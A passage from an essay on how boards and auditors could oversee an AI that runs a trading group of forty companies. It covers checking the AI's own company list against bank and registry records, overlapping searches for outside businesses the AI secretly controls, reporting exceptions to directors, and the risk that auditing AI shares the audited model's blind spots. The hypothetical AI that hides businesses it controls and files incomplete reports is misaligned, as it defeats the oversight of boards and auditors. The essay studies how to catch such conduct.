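A developer could get much of this evidence now without going through the AI. An auditor who starts from the AI's list of companies will miss any company it omits, in every later check. If she starts from registrations, bank logins and computing bills instead, she can check the AI's list against the companies she finds. Any company missing from the list would show that the AI's reporting is incomplete.

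Exposure is the row a board would most easily overlook. Suppose each of the forty companies may guarantee up to $2 million of its suppliers' debts. No single guarantee looks alarming, but the group could owe $80 million if one downturn hit every supplier. If the companies also guarantee each other's loans, a total of the guarantees may count one debt several times, and a total of the loans alone may miss promises made to outsiders. Someone has to work out how much the group would pay if several companies failed together, because no single company's accounts contain that figure.

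Checking everything on the list also takes two professions. Safety evaluators read logs and test models, and financial auditors review bank statements, but neither group usually does the other's work. Both could miss the marketing firm, because an evaluator might see the AI email a contractor about setting up a small business and consider it routine, and an auditor might see only a customer that pays its bills.

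Suppose again that the AI secretly controls three of the 1,200 outside businesses that the group trades with. A search of the logs for unusual contact flags 60 businesses, including two of the three. A search of the payments for firms that buy about as much as they sell flags 40, also including two of the three. On either list, the AI does not control at least 19 out of 20 of the businesses. If the errors in the two searches are unrelated, about three businesses will appear on both lists, and roughly two in five of those will be under the AI's control. However, on average only 1.3 of the three businesses the AI controls will appear on both lists. The auditors would do best to investigate the businesses on both lists first and then draw a sample from the rest.

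### Whether anyone could read it all

The usual objection to giving boards and auditors more information is that they would have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams backed by decades of established procedure.

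The forty companies make 130,000 transactions a quarter, too many for a board to read. Even if their overseers sent the board only one in a thousand, each director would have 130 to read, which would take almost eleven hours at five minutes each. Few boards would do it, and directors who only skimmed the list could still say they had seen it.

A board needs far less than that. Suppose the overseers report only changes and exceptions, and in one quarter they list three new companies, five higher spending limits, one account whose balance the bank did not confirm, and twelve large customers whose owners nobody could identify. Directors can discuss 21 items properly in an afternoon. The main risk is then that the list is incomplete, as it was at Enron, where the audit committee's short list omitted two transactions.

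So someone other than the person who compiled the list should test it. An auditor could use the bank statements and registers to draw 50 items that should have reached the board under its own rules, and check whether they did. If staff had omitted 5% of such items, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one omission. The work is modest, but the directors have to write rules precise enough for an auditor to apply, and "anything material" is too vague.

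Krell's criticism applies more strongly to safety evaluators, who have no agreed list of exceptions and don't know in advance what a worrying log looks like. More staff would help them, as he suggests, and so would a narrower scope. Six people could examine one trading AI and its forty companies in some depth if they did not also have to study the developer's training runs.

### Trade secrets and shared blind spots

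Developers fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks between developers and evaluators about having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Two people who knew about the talks said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

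The fear has some basis, because facts that reveal a danger can also be commercially valuable. In November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, based on internal data and interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped rivals go faster too.

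That argument is much weaker for trading companies. A rival could learn nothing about how to train a model from a list of companies, a bank balance or the name of a supplier's owner, so a developer that cited trade secrets to withhold its list of companies would deserve suspicion. Prices and customer lists are sensitive, but financial auditors see those at every client and keep them confidential. The agents' logs are a harder case, because the reasoning in them might help a competitor copy the model. An auditor could read the logs on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law allows, and take away only her conclusions.

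The board and the auditor need the unredacted findings, while the public mainly needs a published account of what the auditor examined, what she concluded and what the developer would not let her see. The redaction rule that METR negotiated with Anthropic meets the public's need fairly well, because it lets METR describe and dispute what was removed.

The last objection is the most serious because auditors will have to use AI to cope with the volume, and that AI may share the audited AI's blind spots, as the AI manager in Project Vend shared Claudius's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with the help of AI agents, later wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

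Checking deals with another developer's model as well helps more if the two models tend to miss different deals. Suppose each model misses 10% of irregular deals. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the second model misses half of the deals that the first one misses, 5% get past both. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so an auditor should not assume the lower figure.

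If an auditor plants 50 irregular deals in a copy of the records and her tools find 45, they probably catch between 78% and 97% of deals like those. The result would not cover kinds of deals that nobody thought to plant. An AI asked to invent examples may produce only the kinds it already recognises, so former fraud investigators would be a better source.

An ordinary program can do many of the checks in the table without a language model. It can match payments to ledger entries, add up guarantees, look for money that returns to where it started, and list accounts that a bank did not confirm. It does not share the AI's blind spots, but it can only follow the rules people give it. An auditor could reserve language models for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the importer's "advisory services" resemble real advice, and have a person read a random sample of the cases the model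 cleared.
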